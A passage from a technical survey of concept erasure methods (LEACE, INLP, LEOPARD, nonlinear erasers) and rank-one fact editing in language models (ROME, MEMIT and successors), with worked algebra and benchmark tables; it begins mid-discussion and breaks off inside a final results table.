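LEACE and the orthogonal projection preserve the same information for a newly trained linear classifier. They differ in their effect on the model's existing layers, which read p from the second entry. In that entry, LEACE leaves a variance of 0.64 and the orthogonal projection only about 0.35. INLP does the most damage because its first classifier uses z alone. After the first projection, the second classifier can use only p, so the second projection deletes p entirely.

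Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, turn this kind of damage into a measure of interference between two concepts:

interference = 1 − (score for p after erasing z)/(score for p before)

The score is how much better a probe predicts p than a constant guess does. In the example, the interference is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Whenever a linear probe could predict p perfectly before erasure, the interference is the squared correlation between p and the best linear prediction of z. It rises from 9% at a correlation of 0.3 to 81% at 0.9.

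The subtraction can also introduce information about the concept where there was none. If p and z are uncorrelated on new inputs, the original second entry carries no linear information about z, but the erased version, p − 0.6z, has a correlation of −0.51 with z. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that linear guardedness holds for the data used to fit the eraser but not necessarily for other data.

Erasure over a whole dataset can also leave the concept readable within parts of it. Among inputs with the same p, the output p − 0.6z varies only with z, so it reveals the concept completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guardedness over all the data from guardedness within each group that shares a task label. It also discusses SPLINCE, a linear eraser that preserves the activations' covariance with the task label. If p is that label, the only linear map that both erases z and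 preserves this covariance returns a multiple of p − 0.6z. Rescaling doesn't change the output's correlation with p, which is 0.8, the same as for LEACE. SPLINCE can therefore help a classifier that relies on the original covariance, but in this example it can't restore the lost information.

### Probes that learn the wrong feature

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) traced a further weakness of INLP to its classifiers. They proved that a classifier trained to detect a concept can use features of the main task even when the concept's own features would give 100% accuracy.

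A linear classifier trained to predict gender can also give weight to profession, because common training methods favour a wider margin between the groups. Suppose an activation is (m, g), where m represents a person's profession and g their gender, and the women and men closest to the boundary lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) respectively. They are 2 apart along the gender axis but 2√2, or about 2.8, apart along the diagonal, so the classifier uses both entries.

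Say the classifier's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out changes the profession entry to

m' = m − 0.6 × (0.6m + 0.8g) = 0.64m − 0.48g

Suppose two people both have m = 0.5, but one has g = 2 and the other has g = −2. A classifier that predicts profession from the sign of m predicts the same profession for both. After the projection intended to remove gender, their profession entries are −0.64 and 1.28, so the same classifier now predicts different professions for them because of their gender.

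Kumar and colleagues showed that later rounds of INLP can't reverse this mixing, and that enough rounds can delete all the information in the activations. In their tests on language inference, sentiment analysis, detecting mentions in tweets, and an artificial task, INLP removed more task information as the concept became more strongly correlated with the task, until the task classifier did no better than chance. Training the model to defeat a concept classifier also failed to remove the concept fully.

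These failures make it harder to use erasure to test what a model relies on. If accuracy falls after INLP, the model may have relied on the erased concept or on something else that INLP removed.

### Removing parts of speech

*LEACE* shows how the choice of eraser can change such a conclusion. The researchers erased part of speech (noum, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model filled in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP, whereas with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. A researcher using INLP would therefore have concluded that BERT relies on part of speech in much earlier layers than LEACE suggests.

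Since later layers can rebuild an erased concept, the researchers also tried concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at the input to every layer. They fitted the first eraser, passed the erased activations through the first layer, fitted the second eraser to the result, and so on. Fitting every eraser to the unmodified model's activations could fail, because each erasure changes what later layers receive.

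They compared scrubbing with the removal of random subspaces of the same size, and with SAL, an eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table shows how well four of the seven models they tested could still predict text, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No erasure | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
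|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech, and that SAL would have overstated this reliance because it damages more of the other features. But LEACE may overstate it too. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing made predictions worse than the baseline that ignores context. Missing information about part of speech can't explain this alone, since a model with no information about context could still match the baseline. The erasure must also have disrupted other computations, perhaps by producing activations unlike any the layers normally receive.

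The random subspaces are also a weak comparison, because they probably hold less of the variance than directions related to part of speech do. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 17 random dimensions hold on average only 0.4% of the variance. *LEACE* calls for tests with much narrower concepts and with measures of the model's behaviour.

### Similar concepts in image models

Damage to related concepts is easiest to see in generated images. *Erasing More Than Intended* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench to test five methods that erase concepts from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. These methods fine-tune or edit the model's weights or adjust how it represents the prompt, so they are not linear erasers like LEACE, but the problem of separating a concept from related ones is the same.

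For instance, the researchers asked for images of tigers and cheetahs after erasing "cat", and for Cézanne's style after erasing Van Gogh's. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to check whether each picture showed what the prompt requested. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the erased concept (lower is better) and the second is for similar concepts (higher is better).

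| Method | Objects: erased / similar | Artists: erased / similar |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% / 85.0% | 72.3% / 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% / 82.7% | 21.1% / 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% / 65.9% | 15.1% / 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% / 66.4% | 20.2% / 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% / 64.3% | 14.5% / 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% / 65.4% | 8.7% / 22.8% |

UCE did the least damage to similar concepts but often left the erased object recognisable. Receler erased the most in both columns, but accuracy on similar artists fell by two thirds. After it erased a concept such as "goldfish", accuracy on closely related members of the same category, such as "koi", fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. It also damaged concepts that people merely mention together. When it erased one half of a pair like "sun and moon", accuracy on the other half fell from 88.5% to 57.5%.

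The trade-off doesn't always hold. MACE erased more objects than ESD and preserved similar ones about equally well, so the damage depends partly on the method, not just on how similar the concepts are.

### Matching whole distributions

An eraser has to match more than the class means to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering a concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, is designed to make the entire distribution of activations the same for every class. It learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and reduces the classes' maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero only if they are identical. A "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first, because matching distributions approximately can leave small differences between the means.

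LEOPARD assumes that the concept's information lies in a subspace that a projection can remove. In the earlier example with z = x₁x₂, it could keep x₁ and discard x₂. This would erase z, because x₁ has the same distribution in both classes. But any later layer that used x₂ would lose that input, even though x₂ alone carries no information about z.

The same damage occurs in real data. The table shows how accurately small neural networks could predict gender and profession from BERT's activations on biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier erasers that use nonlinear maps.

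| Method | Dimensions kept | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Chance | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

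LEOPARD had to discard about 600 of the 768 dimensions to bring gender prediction close to chance, which lowered accuracy on professions by 14.5 percentage points. FaRM and KRaM lowered it even more. On tweets, however, FaRM and KRaM did better than LEOPARD. They reduced the prediction of dialect to 53.7% while keeping 73.9% accuracy on sentiment, whereas the figures for LEOPARD were 57.2% and 70.2% with 15 dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

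### An eraser that can rebuild the original

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, start from the idea that an eraser should remove the concept and nothing else. They train an encoder e that turns an activation x into an erased representation r = e(x), and a decoder d that must rebuild x from r and the concept z:

loss = ‖x − d(r, z)‖² + λ × dependence(r, z)

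The dependence term is a statistic that is zero only if r and z are independent. The decoder receives z separately, so r only needs to contain the rest of the information about x. In the example with z = x₁x₂, r could again be x₁, since the decoder can compute x₂ as z × x₁.

The theorem assumes that each activation is a one-to-one function of the concept z and other content u that is independent of z. If the reconstruction is perfect and r is independent of z, then r keeps all the information in u, and no classifier of any kind can recover z from r. The theorem describes an ideal solution and doesn't guarantee that training on a finite sample will find it.

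The method improved the trade-off considerably. On BERT's activations for biographies, it reduced accuracy at predicting gender to about 56% and kept accuracy at predicting profession at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the strongest competitor, a nonlinear eraser called Obliviator, kept profession accuracy at about 61% when it used task labels and 56% when it didn't. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) notes that its results depend on the length of training. Too little training limits how much useful information the encoder can preserve, while too much initial training without erasure can make the concept harder to remove.

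Simai and colleagues' method also kept more profession information than Obliviator did with activations from three larger or newer models. But in LLaMA-3.2-1B, accuracy at predicting gender was still about 63% at the reported setting.

These tests trained new classifiers on the erased representation. Putting it back into a language model is harder, because small reconstruction errors accumulate as the model generates text. To make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, Simai and colleagues kept the original activation and added only the difference between two reconstructions:

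h' = h + β × (d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic))

At β = 1, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Stronger steering, at β = 3, reduced toxicity to 0.018 but damaged the text. Perplexity rose to 6.86, and the similarity between prompt and continuation fell from 0.387 to 0.263. The method usually had lower perplexity than simpler steering methods at a similar level of relevance to the prompt.

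### Why correlated information can't all survive

No eraser, however flexible, can keep everything about a feature that correlates with the concept. Let H(p) be the entropy of a feature p, which is the amount of information needed to specify it, and let I(p; z) be the amount that p and the concept z share. If a representation r is independent of z, then

I(p; r) ≤ H(p) − I(p; z)

Perfectly erasing a concept z removes at least I(p; z) of the information about p. For example, suppose p is a yes-or-no label that is "yes" half of the time and matches a two-valued concept on 80% of inputs. The label carries 1 bit of information and shares 0.28 bits of it with the concept, so a perfect eraser can preserve at most 0.72 bits.

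Simai and colleagues tested what happens when their independence assumption fails. They generated artificial activations from three hidden numbers and a concept that depended on the first number to an adjustable degree. At every degree of dependence, a neural network could predict the concept from the erased representation only about as well as chance. The second and third numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first became gradually harder to recover as the concept depended on it more, and this is where the formula predicts the loss.

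An extreme case shows that complete erasure may be the wrong goal. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a model that represents the verb on one axis and its number, singular or plural, on another. In its text, "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Removing the number axis leaves the verb, which still reveals the number. Erasing all information about number would therefore require deleting the verb too.

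Guerner and colleagues propose a different standard. They split activations into a concept part and a remainder, then recombine the parts independently, so that "go" also appears with a plural component. Erasure succeeds if the remainder carries no information about number under this artificial distribution, and removing the number axis fully meets this standard. In real language models, a single direction identified using LEACE contained much of the information about verbal number, and removing it left other information relatively intact. Changing the activation along this direction controlled the number of the generated verb in two models, but the same approach did not control grammatical gender in French.

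The appropriate standard depends on the purpose. To hide gender from any later classifier, one has to remove correlated features as well, because they reveal gender. But a test of whether a model uses its own representation of gender needs to leave those features in place.

Pont and Garth offer a way to reduce the damage to the task when erasure is incomplete. Before erasing a concept, they transform the activations to lower its measured interference with the task. Across several datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points at a similar level of leakage. The gain is compatible with the limit above, which applies to representations that are fully independent of the concept and doesn't determine how close a given eraser comes to it.

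## Rank-one fact editing and its model of an MLP layer as a linear memory

Fact editing has a narrower aim than concept erasure. It tries to change one fact and leave everything else as it was. Meng and colleagues' method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix as a lookup table and rewrites a single entry. The algebra guarantees that the new entry is correct. Side effects arise because the edit also changes other entries, and because the model doesn't recall facts exactly as a lookup table would.

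### Causal tracing

To find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, they saved every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they added the noise again but put back one of the saved activations.

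The effect of that activation is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 raised it by 8.7 percentage points. To compare the roles of the MLP and attention, the researchers restored the outputs of each in ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention outputs. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers.

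This led Meng and colleagues to hypothesize that when the model recalls a fact, MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add vectors that describe its properties, and attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, so ROME edits only one layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

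### The matrix as a memory

Let W be the second matrix of that layer's MLP. If the columns of K are the keys that the memory holds and the columns of V are their values, then

WK ≈ V

Meng and colleagues assume that training has made the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible, which implies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

They then look for a new matrix W' that keeps this error as small as possible while returning a chosen value v∗ for a chosen key k∗. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising something under a constraint, give

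W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives the update:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The condition W'k∗ = v∗ then determines Λ:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗)/(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The old values V don't appear in the formula for the update, so computing it doesn't require knowing what the memory contains. Training doesn't actually solve a least-squares problem, but this matters less than it might seem because, for any W, the same update sends k∗ to v∗ with the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the keys in K. A bigger problem is that this total counts every output direction equally, although later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

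Since the keys in K are unknown, Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys recorded while running the model on Wikipedia articles, using all tokens, not just subject names. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) points out that C is invertible only if the sample contains at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries (6,400 in GPT-2 XL).

### Choosing the key and the value

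ROME reads the key at the last token of the subject's name and averages it over random prefixes xⱼ, because the text before the name affects it:

k∗ = (1/N) × (sum of k(xⱼ + subject) over N prefixes)

The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, which the model generates, while the appendix describes 20. Leaving out the prefixes lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1, and longer prefixes made little difference.

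To find the value, ROME replaces the MLP's output at the same token with a vector z and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise the sum of two terms:

- the average of −log P(new answer) when the model completes the factual prompt after each prefix
- the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without z after "The Space Needle is a"

The first term makes the model answer "Paris". The second penalises changes to how the model describes the subject, so that it still calls the Space Needle a tower. After at most 20 steps, z becomes v∗. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

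### How much of the change leaks to other keys

For any other key k, the update changes the output by

W'k − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The first factor is the change meant for k∗. The second is the leak, the fraction of this change that k receives. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao et al., 2024) derives the same fraction and shows that it measures the overlap between the keys k and k∗ after whitening, the rescaling that LEACE also uses.

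Suppose keys have two entries, C is the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1), and k∗ = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 1.25, so the leak to a key (k₁, k₂) is

(0.25k₁ + k₂)/1.25 = 0.2k₁ + 0.8k₂

The table compares this with an update that ignores the covariance by setting C to the identity matrix.

| Key | Leak with C = diag(4, 1) | Leak with C = identity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 100% | 100% |
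| (2, 0) | 40% | 100% |
| (2, −0.5) | 0% | 75% |
| (1, 0.9) | 92% | 95% |

The first entry tends to be large on ordinary text, so an update that depended on it would disturb many inputs. The correction therefore makes the update depend mainly on the second entry. This protects (2, 0) and (2, −0.5) but gives little protection to (1, 0.9), which is almost the same as the edited key.

In a real model, the leak to ordinary text should be small. If we scale C to equal the average of kkᵀ over the sample, the average squared leak is 1/(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the sample equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. If k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is close to that average, the root-mean-square leak is about 1/√6,400 = 1/80, or 1.3%.

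Hu and colleagues measured the leak between 128 subjects in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some large ones. In the first layer of four models, the leak between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 95%. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French should therefore change Bukovsky's too. In GPT-J, the leak between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" was 100%. Hu and colleagues attribute the large leak in such pairs to related knowledge, but the names in each pair also end in the same characters. At the first layer, the model has had little opportunity to combine a name's last token with the earlier ones, so the shared endings may explain much of the overlap.

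They also report that leaks are weaker in larger models. However, they measured this using kurtosis, which describes how sharply peaked a distribution is and how heavy its tails are, and which would stay the same if every leak doubled in size.

### Why ROME first looked specific

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as the claim that a university in Ankara is in Glasgow. The efficacy score measures how often the edited model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt, and the paraphrase score measures the same on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures how often the old answer has the higher probability on prompts about neighbouring subjects. MEND, a rival method, uses a second network trained to predict weight changes.

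| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
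| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Every other method in the table either failed on many paraphrases or damaged neighbouring facts. ROME did well on both measures, and its neighbourhood score was only 2.7 points below the unedited model's in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 points below in GPT-J. These results made it reasonable to call ROME specific, although it looked less specific on CounterFact+ and later tests.

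The original results also suggest that edits affect neighbourhood prompts in a way the neighbourhood score doesn't capture. Meng and colleagues reported how much more probable the old, correct answer was than the new one on these prompts. After editing with ROME, the average gap shrank from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and from 7.3 to 5.2 in GPT-J, although the correct answer usually remained more probable.

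### MEMIT

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once and to several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it finds the change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of this change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because editing one layer changes the next one's input.

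MEMIT also drops the requirement that each key return exactly its new value. In each layer it computes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, those of R are the changes wanted for them, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old associations more and inserts new ones less fully. For a single fact, a key k receives this fraction of the wanted change:

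(k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k)/(1 + k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗)

With C₀ = diag(4, 1) and k∗ = (1, 1), the edited key receives 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the intended change, and the key (2, 0) receives 0.5/2.25, or 22%. Both changes are smaller than with ROME, but the change at (2, 0) is still 40% of the change at the edited key. The softer update therefore reduces the off-target change only by weakening the edit. In tests with few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific.

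### One layer for the whole process

ROME makes four approximations, each of which can cause a different kind of failure. The first is to treat recall as if it happened in a single layer. If other layers also supply the fact, an edit can override the old answer without removing it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether ROME works best where causal tracing locates a fact. They ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits at every tested layer except the last achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

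Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best around the layers that tracing identified, but they compared averages over many facts. When Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, they found no such relationship. Tracing predicted where edits would work nearly as badly when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit isn't evidence that the layer held the original fact. Makelov and colleagues similarly argued that a successful patch doesn't show that the model uses the patched direction.

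### One key for every mention

ROME also assumes that one averaged key can represent every mention of the subject. Only the averaged key is sure to receive exactly the intended change. In the two-dimensional example, a mention with the key (1, 0.5) would receive 60% of the intended change, and one with the key (1, 1.5) would receive 140%. The edit could therefore fail in some contexts and be too strong in others.

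The last token of a subject's name isn't always the right place to read the key. Causal tracing showed that when GPT-2 XL predicted the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it relied on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". For the maker of Windows Media Player, it relied on "Windows".

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, measured how preceding text affects edits. They used MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B, such as "Michael Jordan plays soccer", and counted an edit as successful only if the model's text contained the new answer and never the old one. With no preceding text, 90.9% of edits succeeded. The success rate fell to 72.7% after a sentence with a word related to the old answer, such as FIBA, the basketball federation, and to 46.4% after a sentence containing the old answer itself, such as one about Jordan playing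 basketball at school.

Unrelated sentences did much less harm, so the content of the text mattered more than its presence. When the researchers computed keys and values using more relevant prefixes and penalised differences between contexts, success rose to 55.4% after the old answer and 83.1% after a related word. The averaged key and value therefore explain part of the problem, and other layers may explain some of the rest. In one example, an edit changed Tim Cook's employer to Amazon, but after a question about the iPhone, "Apple" gradually re-emerged in the later layers. The test is also strict, since a text that starts with basketball may well mention it again.

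### Average text instead of neighbouring facts

The matrix C describes keys from ordinary text, so the update minimises the average change in the layer's output on such text. It can still change the output for the few keys that resemble the edited one, because they contribute almost nothing to the average. This is likely to affect subjects of the same kind, such as other towers or other buildings in Seattle.

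Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, examined what edited subjects have in common with their neighbours. They ran SVD on the keys of 10,000 subjects and treated the leading directions as components that many subjects share. In Llama 3 8B, the shared components of each key accounted for 28% of MEMIT's squared change on prompts about the edited facts and 68% on prompts about neighbouring facts.

The SUIT method removes the shared components from the key before computing the update and restricts the change in value to two directions. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, the model edited with SUIT still correctly answered 74.2% of the neighbouring prompts that it had answered correctly before, compared with 28.2% for MEMIT and 31.0% for AlphaEdit, a null-space method that SUIT builds on. The changes to the key and the value both contributed to this improvement. Removing too much of the key also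 weakened the intended edits, because some of the shared components help identify the subject.

A larger sample of Wikipedia wouldn't solve this problem. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* reports that MEMIT already uses about 44 million tokens in practice, and more tokens would only improve the estimate of the average. *AnyEdit++* (2026) nevertheless describes an editor that estimates C from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. *LOKI* (2026) avoids the corpus by computing its projections from the model's weights. It does this partly to save time, reporting that collecting the statistics for all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B takes about 25 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

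### One value for every question about the subject

ROME optimises the value for one relation, such as the Space Needle's location, but the model retrieves it whenever the subject appears. Each token in a transformer attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key at the end of "The Space Needle" can't depend on the words that follow. The prompts "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore produce the same key and retrieve the same new value. The only protection for the subject's other properties is the penalty on changes to the model's output for one prompt, "The Space Needle is a".

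Meng and colleagues found cases where this penalty wasn't enough, and called the result "essence drift". After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL sometimes described it as "a standard for Microsoft Office" instead of a game. GPT-J was less prone to such errors.

The same approximation makes it difficult to change two facts about one subject. If a second edit uses the same key as the first, it replaces the first edit's value with its own, and the first edit is lost unless the new value happens to preserve it. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, confirmed this problem using 4,503 subjects with at least three facts each. In GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often when the second edit concerned the same subject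 than when it concerned a different one. Of the six methods they tested, only ROME, MEMIT and a closely related method, which all compute their updates from keys and values, did markedly worse when the edits shared a subject.

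## Which facts a rank-one edit changes, and which it fails to change

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed the prompt with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". The researchers call this the problem of "loud facts".

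The neighbourhood prompts in CounterFact never mention the edited subject, so they can't detect side effects that appear only when it is mentioned. CounterFact+ therefore puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, after an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still French.

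Besides the neighbourhood score, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit. If P(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and P*(w) its probability afterwards, this is

sum over all w of P(w) × log(P(w)/P*(w))

The table shows the results for GPT-J after single edits.

| Method | Neighbourhood score: CounterFact / CounterFact+ | KL divergence, in millionths: CounterFact / CounterFact+ |
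|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 / 0.63 | – |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 0.79 / 0.54 | 3.2 / 5.2 |
| ROME | 0.79 / 0.33 | 3.5 / 18 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 9.9 |

The unedited model's score also falls, by 20 points. The added sentence ends with the wrong answer, and language models tend to repeat recent words, so part of every drop comes from the prompt rather than the edit. A fairer comparison is with the unedited model on the same prompts. On CounterFact, ROME scores 4 points below it and MEMIT 1 point below. On CounterFact+, the gaps are 30 and 23 points, compared with 9 for limited fine-tuning. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the edit's effect, because the added sentence contains both the subject and the new answer, and the two could reinforce each other.

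The KL values are too small to be the sum in the formula. A divergence of 18 millionths would limit the average change in any answer's probability to about 0.3 percentage points. Yet on these prompts, the correct answer's probability was on average 11 points higher than the new answer's in the unedited model and 12 points lower in the model edited with ROME. The researchers may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. The ratios are still informative. Adding the edited statement multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for limited fine-tuning.

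ROME did worse in the smaller GPT-2 XL, where its neighbourhood score fell from 0.76 to 0.14 while the unedited model's fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

How the key is built explains these results. The edited matrix returns the new value wherever the subject's name appears, and attention can carry its effects to any later token, even in a sentence about Obama. A prompt without the name receives only the leak, the small fraction of the change that reaches other keys. CounterFact measures this leak, while CounterFact+ measures how the full change affects the text after the name. Limited fine-tuning looks better on CounterFact+, but its edits carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases in Meng and colleagues' tests.

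### Several facts about one subject

Duan and colleagues measured how much edits to the same subject disturb one another by using MEMIT to insert one, two or three facts per subject into GPT-J, keeping the total number of facts the same. Edits succeeded less often, on both the original prompts and paraphrases, as the number of facts per subject rose. The neighbourhood score and the model's perplexity hardly changed, so the usual specificity tests would not have revealed the problem. Testing on CounterFact would not have revealed it either, because that dataset averages only 1.1 facts per subject, compared with 4.9 in Duan and colleagues' own dataset, S²RKE.

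MEMIT-Merge, an extension of MEMIT, avoids the conflict by searching for a single value that produces all of a subject's new answers. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that a model edited this way often completes the original statement with the new answer but gives the old one when a user asks for the same fact in a question or an instruction. The words before the subject's name differ between these forms, which changes the key slightly.

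They compared two quantities in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tolerance is the length of the random noise that they could add to the new value before the model's accuracy on the edited statements fell below a threshold such as 90%. The deviation is how far the edit's contribution moves when the question takes another form:

deviation = ‖ΔW(k' − k)‖

Here ΔW is the change to the weight matrix, k is the key from the original statement and k' is the key from the new form. The tolerance averaged 92.9 for single facts but fell to 23.3 when one value had to work for several facts. The researchers attribute this drop to nearly orthogonal gradients for different facts, which left few values that satisfied all of them. The average deviation was 26.1, just above the lower tolerance, even though k and k' had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

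They attribute the size of the deviation to a "covariance trap" caused by the covariance matrix C, which ROME and MEMIT use to limit an edit's effect on ordinary text. The update contains C⁻¹, which magnifies differences between keys along directions where keys normally vary little. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the deviation to 17.4.

Whether C makes an edit more fragile depends on how rewording moves the key, as the two-dimensional example in the discussion of ROME shows. In that example, C was diag(4, 1) and the edited key was (1, 1). If rewording moves the key to (1, 0.9), it receives 92% of the intended change with C and 95% with the identity matrix, so C makes the edit more fragile. If rewording moves the key to (0.9, 1) instead, it receives 98% with C and 95% with the identity, so C makes the edit less fragile.

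The measurements support the explanation better than the researchers' derivation does. The derivation assumes that kᵀC⁻¹(k' − k) is close to zero, but the deviation from a single edit is proportional to this quantity, so under that assumption it would vanish instead of growing. Comparing the deviation with the tolerance is also rough, because the tolerance comes from random noise, whereas the deviation points along the change that the edit makes.

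Their remedy, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix. It also averages each fact's gradients over several forms of the question before looking for a shared value. The table shows results on 2,000 instruction-style questions about S²RKE facts.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 44.7% | 63.6% |
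| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 22.4% | 41.2% | 65.3% |
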